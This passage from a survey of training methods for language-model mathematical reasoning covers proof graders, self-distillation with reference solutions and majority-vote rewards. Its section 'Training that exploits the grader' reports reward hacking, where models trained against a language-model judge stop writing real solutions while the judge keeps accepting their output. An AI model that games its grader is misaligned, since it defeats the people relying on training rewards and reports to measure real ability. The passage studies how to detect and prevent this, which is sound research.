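In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used marking schemes to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. They first fine-tuned the model on proofs by a far larger one, then trained it with GRPO. In the GRPO stage, the small model wrote 16 proofs per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each from 0 to 7. After this stage, the model's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on the problems that Ma and colleagues had collected, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on a second set of proof problems. Its accuracy on olympiad problems with short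 answers rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although it had not trained on answer-only questions. The marking schemes may not account for all of these gains, because the GRPO stage also trained the model to continue from summaries of its earlier work.

### Judging the whole proof

A judge can also accept or reject a proof as a whole. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 4,557 proof exercises from mathematics textbooks. A second model, GLM-5.2, compared each proof in eight separate reviews with a reference solution that the first model never saw. The reward was 1 if the proof passed all eight reviews and −1 otherwise.

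After 50 steps of GRPO with this reward alone, the share of test proofs judged correct rose from 55.7% to 68.5%. In probability and statistics, which the researchers had left out of the training problems, it rose from 60.8% to 74.1%. A version of the model that could consult the textbook while it worked improved from 51.5% to 74.9% with the same reward, and to 79.5% with extra rewards for using the textbook well.

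Reference proofs can therefore be used for reinforcement learning without a separate final-answer label. But GLM-5.2 also contributes to the supervision, because every reward depends on its mathematical ability to interpret both arguments. The test scores also depend on a model's verdicts.

Requiring eight acceptances makes the judge stricter. Suppose one review accepts 30% of flawed proofs and 95% of valid ones. If the reviews erred independently, fewer than one flawed proof in 10,000 would pass all eight, but only 66% of valid proofs would pass. But reviews tend to share their mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which the votes of nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes, and eight reviews by a single model may share even more of their mistakes.

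Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, use reference solutions to train the judge itself. Several models rephrase reference proofs, fill in steps that the researchers removed, or write proofs of their own, which produces many subtle errors. Three models then give each new proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers keep it only if all five agree. People check samples from each batch, and the researchers discard batches with too many wrong labels. In the batches that passed, the labels agreed with human judgement 94.3% of the time on average. The final collection has 20,904 examples, including the human reference proofs.

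The verifier reads a problem and a proof, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. It doesn't see a reference solution at this point, so it can also judge proofs of problems that have no written solution. On 238 proofs labelled by people, training raised the 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4%. Yang and colleagues used a smaller verifier to choose among finished proofs, but did not test a verifier as a reward for training a model to write proofs.

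Training the verifier was unstable. Random verdicts are right about half the time, so incoherent reasoning often earned a reward. Once the verifier's text became repetitive or garbled, it often degraded severely within 5 to 10 updates. The researchers prevented this by having another model screen the reasoning and withhold rewards for such text. They also changed how much long and short responses count in each update, because one standard weighting had led to nearly empty reasoning and another to endless repetition.

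### When a valid proof takes another route

A reference shows one way to solve a problem, so a grader may penalize other correct solutions. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and count the best match for each key point, although this raised their average only from 30.7 to 31.1. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide to the expected solution, not a rigid checklist, so that valid alternatives would receive credit.

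Letting a language model give credit for equivalent steps doesn't always improve its grading. o3's grades were closer to the experts' when it could give such credit (0.96 points off) than when it had to follow the scheme strictly (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades were closer under strict instructions (1.23 points off, compared with 1.34).

The QED-Nano researchers also chose strict instructions, because these made GPT-OSS-20B a more accurate grader on proofs that people had graded. Under these instructions, a proof loses points for omitting a step in the marking scheme, perhaps even one that its own method doesn't need. A small grader can therefore be more accurate on average but mark unusual proofs too low, and training with it would push a model towards the reference's method. Giving GPT-OSS-20B the reference solution as well as the marking scheme made it slightly less accurate, so the researchers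 left the reference out.

### Grading reasoning without a reference

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, found that rewarding good reasoning can work better than rewarding correct answers, but they used no reference solutions. Their score combines the model's confidence in its own text, the reasoning's relevance to the question and answer, and the reasoning's coherence. A 70-billion-parameter reward model rates coherence, which counts for 70% of the score.

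In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20 responses to each training question. One copy of the model learned to prefer the response with the highest reasoning score to the one with the lowest. Another learned to prefer a randomly chosen correct response to a randomly chosen wrong one. The original model solved 39.6% of 500 problems from MATH. Training on reasoning scores raised this to 48.4%, while training on answers raised it to 43.4%.

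The advantage was not consistent under GRPO. The Llama model reached 38.0% with the reasoning score as its reward, 40.8% with an answer check and 45.4% with both. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reasoning score did better than the answer check, at 75.8% against 73.8%, and combining them added nothing. The original advantage may also be partly due to how the responses were chosen, since the best and worst of 20 differ more than two random picks. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied most of the score, so the smaller models may have benefited mainly from a larger model's judgement. The study therefore supports grading the reasoning, but provides little evidence about gold rationales.

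### How often are graders wrong?

A false acceptance is a bad attempt that the grader approves, and a false rejection is a good one that it turns down. *Checking the Checkers* collected the figures in the first four rows below. The last two rows follow from the accuracies Yang and colleagues give for all proofs together and for each type of flaw. All values are percentages.

| Grader | What it grades | False acceptance | False rejection |
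|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checking program | Answers to MATH problems | 0 | 10.4 |
| Language model | Answers to MATH problems | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| Weak rubric judge | Medical criteria | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak rubric judge | Science criteria | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, untrained as a verifier | Proofs | 56 | 9 |
| The same model after ProofVerifier training | Proofs | 43 | 10 |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. But the program made only false rejections, while most of the language models erred mainly by accepting too much. ProofVerifier training reduced false acceptances without making the verifier reject many more valid proofs, yet the 8-billion-parameter version still approved more than two in five flawed proofs. The best grader of Ma and colleagues, which combines five runs of o3 with the reference and the marking scheme, gave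 too much credit about as often as too little (10.8% and 12.2%).

These rates can also change during training. In one test that *Checking the Checkers* cites, a grader without references caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In another, researchers trained a model against a weak judge of medical rubrics. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

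### Training that exploits the grader

Random grading errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that a model can trigger by writing certain text are more dangerous, because training makes the model write that text more often. The reward then keeps rising while the solutions get worse.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on MATH in which a language model judged each response as right or wrong. Training collapsed in five of ten runs. The models mostly stopped writing solutions, but the judge still accepted their output. This behaviour was established within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on text that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that the researchers had seen across two datasets. However, newly discovered text of the same kind still fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

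Training does not always collapse. An experienced evaluator read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader, though the automatic grades were occasionally a little generous. However, the evaluator checked the grades from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the final tests, rather than those from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the rewards. Kong and colleagues' run improved steadily enough to raise test scores, but it lasted only 50 steps, far fewer than the runs that collapsed.

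One precaution is to measure progress with a grader that has more information than the one used for training rewards. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) trains on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems with a judge that is given neither the reference solution nor a rubric. For validation, the judge is given both. If the training reward rises while the validation score stays flat, the model is probably learning to get higher scores from the judge without writing better proofs.

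## Does it help to show the solution to a teacher copy of the model?

A grader compares an attempt with the reference solution and gives the whole attempt one score. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses the same reference to give feedback on every token, without a grader or an answer check. It runs two copies of one model. The student copy gets only the problem, as it will at test time, while the teacher copy also gets the reference solution. Researchers use the term "privileged information" for text that only the teacher gets. In OPSD the solution affects only the feedback, whereas a hint in the model's own prompt changes what the model writes during training.

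In principle, a proof would therefore work as well as a solution that ends in a number. But several experiments from the second half of 2026 suggest that the solution is often not what makes the method work.

### How the teacher's predictions train the student

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced OPSD. One training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes a single attempt at the problem.
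2. The teacher gets the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The training code then adds the student's attempt, as if the teacher had written it. The teacher generates no text. It processes the attempt once, which gives its prediction for each next token.
3. The code compares the two copies' predictions at every token, and the update moves the student's towards the teacher's.

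The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it doesn't change as the student learns. If *x* is the problem, *y* the reference solution, *ŷ* the student's attempt and θ₀ the starting parameters, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y,\hat y_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big)\Big].$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two predictions over the whole vocabulary. OPSD compares these predictions on the student's own attempt, including its mistakes, while DAIL, the method that rewrites expert solutions, makes a similar comparison on the rewritten text.

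Suppose the student is working on the problem about Natalia's clips and has written "In May she sold 48". It gives a division sign and a multiplication sign a probability of 0.5 each as the next token. The teacher, which has the solution, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at this token is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37, and reducing it makes the student more likely to divide. Unlike GRPO, OPSD can correct the exact token where an attempt goes wrong. It works even if no attempt succeeds or finishes, and Zhao and colleagues cut attempts off at 1,024 tokens.

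### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by a stronger model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competitions.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
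| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

SFT on the same solutions made every model worse, so OPSD was a better way to use them. OPSD also took much less compute than GRPO, which generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem.

The "best" columns overstate both methods' performance because they take the highest score on each competition separately. For the 4-billion-parameter model, OPSD's best scores come from three different points in training, and by the end of training the model had gained only 0.2 points. The smallest model's gain of 5.4 points is much more convincing. Zhao and colleagues warn that performance can collapse if training continues beyond 100 steps.

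### The thinking-mode confound

Besides the solution, the two copies differed in thinking mode, which Qwen3's prompt format can switch on or off. In thinking mode, the model writes a long exploratory rationale in a separate block before it responds. With thinking off, it skips this block, though the response may still contain worked steps. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off for the student and on for the teacher because this gave the strongest training signal on mathematical words and symbols. They then tested the student with thinking on.

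Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried other combinations in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the same three Qwen3 models and four competitions. The teacher had the full solution in every row.

| Student's thinking in training | Teacher's thinking | Thinking in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 53.5 | 50.7 |
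| On | Off | On | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| Off | On | On | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Off | On | Off | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Off | Off | Off | 15.8 | 15.2 |

Accuracy rose only when a teacher with thinking on trained a student with thinking off. The student also picked up some of the teacher's style. Before training, 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses with thinking off contained "wait". That share rose to 47% after training with a thinking-on teacher and fell to 18% after training with a thinking-off teacher.

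Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment in the third row without giving the teacher a solution. Accuracy still rose to 55.4%, so 1.9 of the 2.7 points did not come from the solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, which gained the most, scored slightly higher without it (41.0% against 40.8%).

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured the solution's contribution by writing six kinds of privileged information for each of 5,319 problems. These ranged from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace averaging almost 5,000 tokens, and all six ended in the same answer. They used the same thinking modes as Zhao and colleagues and tested on new problems from the collection. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no privileged information, 2.4 with either the answer alone or the complete trace,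 and 3.1 with a polished solution.

The polished solution thus added 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4. This is weak evidence because the effect is no longer significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 the model was worse than before training, with or without the trace. When Zhang and colleagues trained either model on long attempts with thinking on, the gains turned into losses, despite the same problems and references.

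### Full solution, bare answer or someone else's solution

Li and colleagues avoided the confound in their other experiments by using the same mode for both copies. They then compared three kinds of privileged information: the full solution, the correct answer alone, and a different problem with its solution. The table gives average accuracy over five models, with the change from before training in brackets. The models are three versions of Qwen3 and two of OLMo-3, with up to 7 billion parameters.

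| What the teacher gets | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 48.6 (−1.0) |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9 (−0.7) | 48.5 (−1.0) |
| Correct answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 44.6 (−5.0) |

The full solution did best with short attempts, but with longer ones it was no better than a solution to a different problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) also replaced each solution with one for a different problem, and their student models still improved. They conclude that a good part of the effect comes from how a worked solution in the prompt changes the teacher's writing, whatever problem it solves.

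Oddly, the bare answer did worst, even below an unrelated solution, which gives the teacher no information about the problem. But some of the differences in the table may come from the prompts' wording or length. For example, the prompt with the full solution encourages the teacher to explore and backtrack, while the one with the answer doesn't. Li and colleagues also tried adding the original chain of thought to the full solution, but Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 35.3% to 30.8%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think stayed at about 59%.

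Another experiment tested whether the answer has to be right. For 3,200 problems with integer answers, the teacher got only an answer, which the prompt described as verified. One run replaced each answer *n* with 10*n* + 1, so 72 would become 721. Another used changes picked at random from a set of 26, such as doubling the number or dropping its last digit.

| Answer given to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
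|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Wrong, 10*n* + 1 | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong, random change | 40.8 | 56.9 |

Showing the teacher correct answers gave no advantage, either in the model that improved or in the one that got worse. Each result comes from a single run. The teacher may also have made some use of the wrong answers, because a number like 721 still begins with the right digits. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the teacher the answer to a different problem. Their student gained 1.7 points, about the same as when the teacher saw no answer.

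### OPSD and GRPO on the same problems

Li and colleagues also compared reference solutions with answer labels directly. They trained three Qwen3 models with OPSD and with GRPO for 50 steps, using the same mathematics problems in the same order. OPSD showed the reference solutions to the teacher copy, while GRPO used the answer labels to check final answers. Both copies of the model in OPSD had thinking mode on. GPU-hours are training time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

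| Model | Accuracy before | OPSD | OPSD, GPU-hours | GRPO | GRPO, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 38.0 | 0.66 | 37.1 | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 60.1 | 1.13 | 62.8 | 172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 60.8 | 2.18 | 63.4 | 280 |

OPSD improved the smallest model slightly more than GRPO did, in less than a hundredth of the time. It made the two larger models worse by 2 to 3 points, while GRPO left them almost unchanged. GRPO took longer mostly because it generated more and longer attempts, with eight per problem of up to 24,576 tokens each. Fifty steps are few for GRPO, so the table doesn't show how much the labels could help with longer training. On programming problems, neither method changed any model's accuracy by more than 1.3 points.

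OPSD was also less predictable. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on long solutions, which brought it to 34.7%. Training that model further with GRPO left it at 33.7%, but using OPSD instead reduced it to 2.0%, and the model hardly ever put an answer in the required box. OPSD also took the newer Qwen3.5-4B from 80.6% to zero, and every response ran to the limit of 81,920 tokens.

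### A good solver can be a poor teacher

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, showed that the teacher can use the solution, which rules out one reason it might fail to help. They took the hardest problems from MATH, kept those that a model had failed 12 times in a row, and let the frozen teacher try them with thinking on. The 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 1.14% on its own, 1.70% with a solution to another problem and 64.20% with the solution to the problem it was solving. This test had only 44 problems, but the effect was nearly as large for the other two teacher sizes, whose accuracy reached 40.5% and 58.6%. In about a third of the improved responses, the teacher had closely copied the solution.

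The solution also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter teacher, continuing from an attempt that had just gone wrong, reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the reference and 66.0% without it. But it could do this by starting again from the reference, without finding the mistake. When Qiu and Agarwal asked the teachers whether a partial attempt was correct so far, those with the solution noticed only 13% to 26% of the errors.

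OPSD only needs the teacher to give a faulty token a low probability, even if it can't point out the error. There was little sign that teachers did this, since in most settings teacher and student disagreed about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. In another test, the researchers used the teacher's probabilities to choose among four continuations from a point just before an error. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then produced more correct solutions (63.1% against 57.4%), but there was no clear difference for the two larger models.

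Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. The teacher had thinking on, while the student had it off in both training and testing. After 20 steps, students whose teachers had the solution were 1 to 2 points ahead. After 100 steps, students whose teachers had only the problem were ahead by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 points at 4 billion and 8.6 points at 8 billion, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When the researchers tested the students with thinking on, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead.

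This method, called reasoning arbitrage, uses the model's thinking mode to train its non-thinking mode, but it transfers only part of the ability. After repeated training on problems they had failed 16 times with thinking off, the models solved 3% to 7% of those problems with thinking off and 62% to 78% with thinking on.

### When the student moves away from the teacher

In some runs, the student doesn't become more like the teacher. Zhao and colleagues found that the student and teacher disagree most about stylistic words such as "wait" and "maybe". To keep these words from dominating the loss, they capped how much any one vocabulary entry can add to it. Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Qiu and Agarwal all set this cap at 0.05.

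In the Natalia's clips example, the division sign adds 0.53 to the loss. The cap replaces this with a constant 0.05, so the division sign no longer contributes to the gradient. The multiplication sign adds −0.16, which is below the cap, so it still contributes. Training can then reduce the loss only by making multiplication more probable, even though the teacher prefers division.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, derive this effect in general. If the student gives token *v* the probability *p_v*, the teacher gives it *q_v*, and *Q* is the teacher's total probability for all capped tokens, the update moves the student towards

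$$r_v = q_v\,\mathbf{1}(v\text{ is not capped}) + Q\,p_v.$$

In the example, *Q* is 0.9, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for division and 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 for multiplication. The student starts at 0.5 for each, so it moves toward multiplication, which is the wrong direction.

He and colleagues used a cap of one ten-millionth, which removes almost every token that the teacher favours, and kept thinking mode off. Without a cap, the 1.7-billion-parameter student moved closer to the teacher, its responses became shorter, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, the 8-billion-parameter student moved away from the teacher, its responses more than doubled in length, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

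They then trained students to move away from the teacher. Accuracy peaked at 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3% for the three model sizes, up from about 14%, 23% and 26%. It rose almost as much when the teacher had a solution to a random other problem (40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%). He and colleagues conclude that the teacher controls how much the student thinks. A model with a solution in its prompt writes briefly and confidently, so a student that moves away from it writes and explores more. Even these peaks are below the 51.5%, 74.9% and 75.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the same models with thinking turned on, so the training seems to have restored an ability that the models already had.

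Even with the larger cap, Li and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher grew during training in eight of ten models. Longer responses didn't always improve accuracy. In the last row of their thinking-mode table, responses became about two and a half times as long with no gain. The cap can't fully explain OPSD's failures, because Qiu and Agarwal saw accuracy decline late in training without the cap.

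### Giving the teacher less, or a different view

Some researchers argue that the solution can help if the teacher gets it in a better form. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 725 competition problems. With the full solution, the teacher solved 95.9% of them at least once in eight attempts, compared with 76.4% without it. Yet the student's score on AIME 2025 dropped from 66% to 56%. Some students referred to "the given solution" when they had not been given one, so they had copied habits that make sense only for the teacher.

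Du and colleagues therefore match what the teacher gets to the student's progress. They turn each solution, without its final answer, into a graph of intermediate results, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. They give the teacher only the results that the student's attempt has established and those that follow directly from them. They also train on easier problems before harder ones and give less weight to feedback that appears to depend on the hidden solution. To detect such feedback, they have the teacher continue the attempt for a few tokens at points where the two copies' predictions differ strongly. If the student assigns this continuation an extremely low probability, the feedback at that point gets little weight.

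*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solution with structured guidance. A 35-billion-parameter model extracts the starting point, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of steps, each with its conditions and result. The example in the paper leaves out the final answer.

In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) show that the teacher's predictions can change a great deal when one correct solution replaces another. To reduce this effect, they make four copies of the solution, hide a random 30% of the tokens in each, and train the student on the average of the teacher's four predictions. For example, if a token gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is 0.5. Averaging reduces the influence of preferences that depend on seeing one particular phrase.

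The table compares the three methods on 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The last row gives pass@8 and the other rows give average accuracy, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the teacher gets | Before | GRPO | Ordinary OPSD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured guidance | 61.8 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Four partial views | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Results within the student's reach | 65.9 | 68.4 | 65.9 | 72.5 |

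Each method beats both ordinary OPSD and GRPO, but the margins are small enough to call for some caution. The four competitions in the last row total only 120 problems, so the lead is eight problems over ordinary OPSD and five over GRPO. In the same comparison, showing the teacher a solution to a different problem gave 68.3%, better than showing it the solution to the problem at hand in its ordinary form. Partial views improved on OPSD by 0.5 to 1.3 points across four models, and the OPSD scores for two of those models are identical to the best ones in the original paper. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 1 hour 36 minutes, compared with 12.5 hours for GRPO.

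The experiments on structured guidance have the most useful controls. Guidance for a different problem of similar type and difficulty left the 4-billion-parameter model at its starting score of 61.8%, and the right steps in an incoherent order raised it to 62.2%. This is some of the best evidence that the content of a solution can matter. However, the researchers chose the best checkpoint separately for each competition, using the test scores. When they used one checkpoint per method, structured guidance scored 0.7 points lower than ordinary OPSD at 1.7 billion parameters, the same at 4 billion and 0.7 points higher at 8 billion.

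In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the best privileged information to give the teacher depended on the size of the student and on the task. They compared full solutions with the final answer alone, the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem and the problem's category.

### When the solution is the only difference

If the teacher and student copies both have thinking on and neither sees a solution, they make identical predictions at the start, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. If only the teacher is then shown a solution, any change in the student must come from that text, which makes this setup a good test of what a solution can contribute.

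In Qiu and Agarwal's runs, ordinary OPSD left the three Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy, while a variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. The variant reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the starting model would predict from the problem. Under the same loss, OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with the purified target and fell to 52.4% with the ordinary one.

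Showing a worked solution to the teacher copy can improve the model through the teacher's predictions, but the gain that remains after these controls is about one to three points. Part of that gain may not come from the mathematics in the solution, because an unrelated text would also make the two copies' predictions differ. Running Purified OPSD with solutions to other problems would help settle this.

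The results give some reason to think gold rationales can work without final answers, because the loss never uses a label and two of the methods withhold the final answer from the teacher. But all the mathematics problems in these comparisons had checkable answers. None of the studies trained on proofs, where a teacher would have to recognise a valid argument that differs from the one in its prompt.

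## Can a model's majority vote replace the answer key?

Majority-vote labels need no outside information, but they rely on correct attempts agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. This is plausible when a problem has one right answer and many possible wrong answers.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tested the idea on PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter predecessor of PaLM 2. They put a few worked examples in front of each training question and had PaLM write *m* = 32 solutions. If these end in the answers *a*₁ to *a_m*, the majority-vote label is

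$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer *a* with the most votes. The researchers kept every solution that ended in *ỹ* and fine-tuned PaLM on them. This is STaR's filter with a vote in place of the known answer.

With voting over many attempts at test time, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. With a single attempt per problem, it rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the original model's accuracy with voting. Training on the voted answers without the reasoning raised single-attempt accuracy to only 61.6%. Huang and colleagues also found that answers that won a larger share of the vote were more often correct.

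### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the model makes 64 attempts, which determine the label *ỹ*. GRPO then trains on 32 of them with the reward

$$R_i = \mathbf{1}(a_i = \tilde y).$$

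A new majority vote is taken each time a question repeats in training, so the labels can improve as the model does. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
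| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Each model was trained separately on each test, so these scores measure how well it adapted to the questions it trained on. However, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others. Majority-vote training also helped a long-reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, raising its AIME 2024 accuracy from 51.7% to 69.2%.

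The trained model can be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On AMC, single attempts by the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above that vote. PaLM, which trained on one fixed set of votes, had only come close to its original majority vote.

The gains depend on what the model can already do. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and by 16.8 on the hardest. On AIME 2024, a Mistral model's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

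### A vote that goes wrong

In a problem from Huang and colleagues' paper, a family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four main courses for 20 dollars each, then adds a 20% tip. The correct total is 108 dollars. One of PaLM's solutions left out the appetizer and got 96. Suppose that a weaker model often makes this mistake, and that its 16 attempts turn out as follows (the votes are invented):

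| Answer | What the attempt does | Attempts | Advantage, vote label | Advantage, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Leaves out the appetizer | 6 | +1.29 | −0.67 |
| 108 | Everything right | 5 | −0.77 | +1.48 |
| 90 | Leaves out the tip | 4 | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| 106 | Tips on the main courses only | 1 | −0.77 | −0.67 |

The vote label is 96, so training makes the model more likely to leave out the appetizer and less likely to solve the problem. Eleven of the 16 rewards are wrong. A wrong label does less damage when the wrong answers are more scattered, because most wrong attempts then don't match the label and correctly get no reward.

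The size of the advantage depends only on how many attempts match the label. If a fraction *f* of the group earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is *f* and the standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). As Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out, each rewarded attempt therefore gets

$$A^{+} = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each matching attempt gets an advantage of 1 when half the attempts agree and 2.65 when only an eighth do. A large advantage for a rare success is useful with a true label, but with a vote label, a small *f* means that no answer clearly dominates, so the label is less reliable when each matching attempt has the most weight.

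The combined push towards the label is still smaller when agreement is weak, because fewer attempts contribute to it. Averaged over all attempts in the group, it is *f* × *A*⁺ = √(*f*(1 − *f*)), which is 0.50 at *f* = 1/2 and 0.33 at *f* = 1/8. But two attempts out of 16 that happen to share an answer exert two thirds as much push as eight that agree.

### A wrong favourite or too few samples

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of wrong votes. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case the majority vote would be wrong even with unlimited attempts. Or the most likely answer may be right, but another answer happens to appear more often in a small sample.

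They analyse the case of two possible answers. If each attempt is correct with probability ρ, the chance *V* that a vote of *m* attempts differs from the model's true favourite satisfies

$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

More attempts therefore make the vote settle on the favourite, whether or not it is correct. At ρ = 0.6, a vote of 15 attempts is wrong 21% of the time and a vote of 65 about 5% of the time. At ρ = 0.4, the vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time and the vote of 65 about 95%. (With more than two answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes, but the same reasoning applies.)

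When Wang and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 16 to 32 and 64, the labels fluctuated less and training became steadier. But agreement alone can't show that the majority answer is wrong, because a consistently wrong model produces as strong a majority as a consistently right one. Correcting a wrong majority requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes verifying the attempts with a tool, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote.

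### Why agreement feeds on itself

A winning answer becomes more likely to win the next vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this mathematically. Let *p* be the total probability of attempts that end in the winning answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized the reward for one vote, the new probability would be

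$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

This multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor each time. If the factor is 2, the probability of the answer 96 in the restaurant example rises from 37.5% to 54.5%, then to 70.6% and 82.8%. Real training moves only part of the way in each update, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 1. The relative probabilities of the solutions that lead to this answer stay the same, so in theory the vote doesn't favour sound reasoning over faulty reasoning that reaches the same answer.

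He and colleagues checked this on 25 problems, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one at a time. They rewarded confident text instead of agreement, which should have a similar effect. On 22 of the problems, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Training on one problem can also change the model's answers to others, which the formula doesn't account for. After training on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, the model correctly answered two problems outside the training data that it had previously got wrong.

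### Collapse

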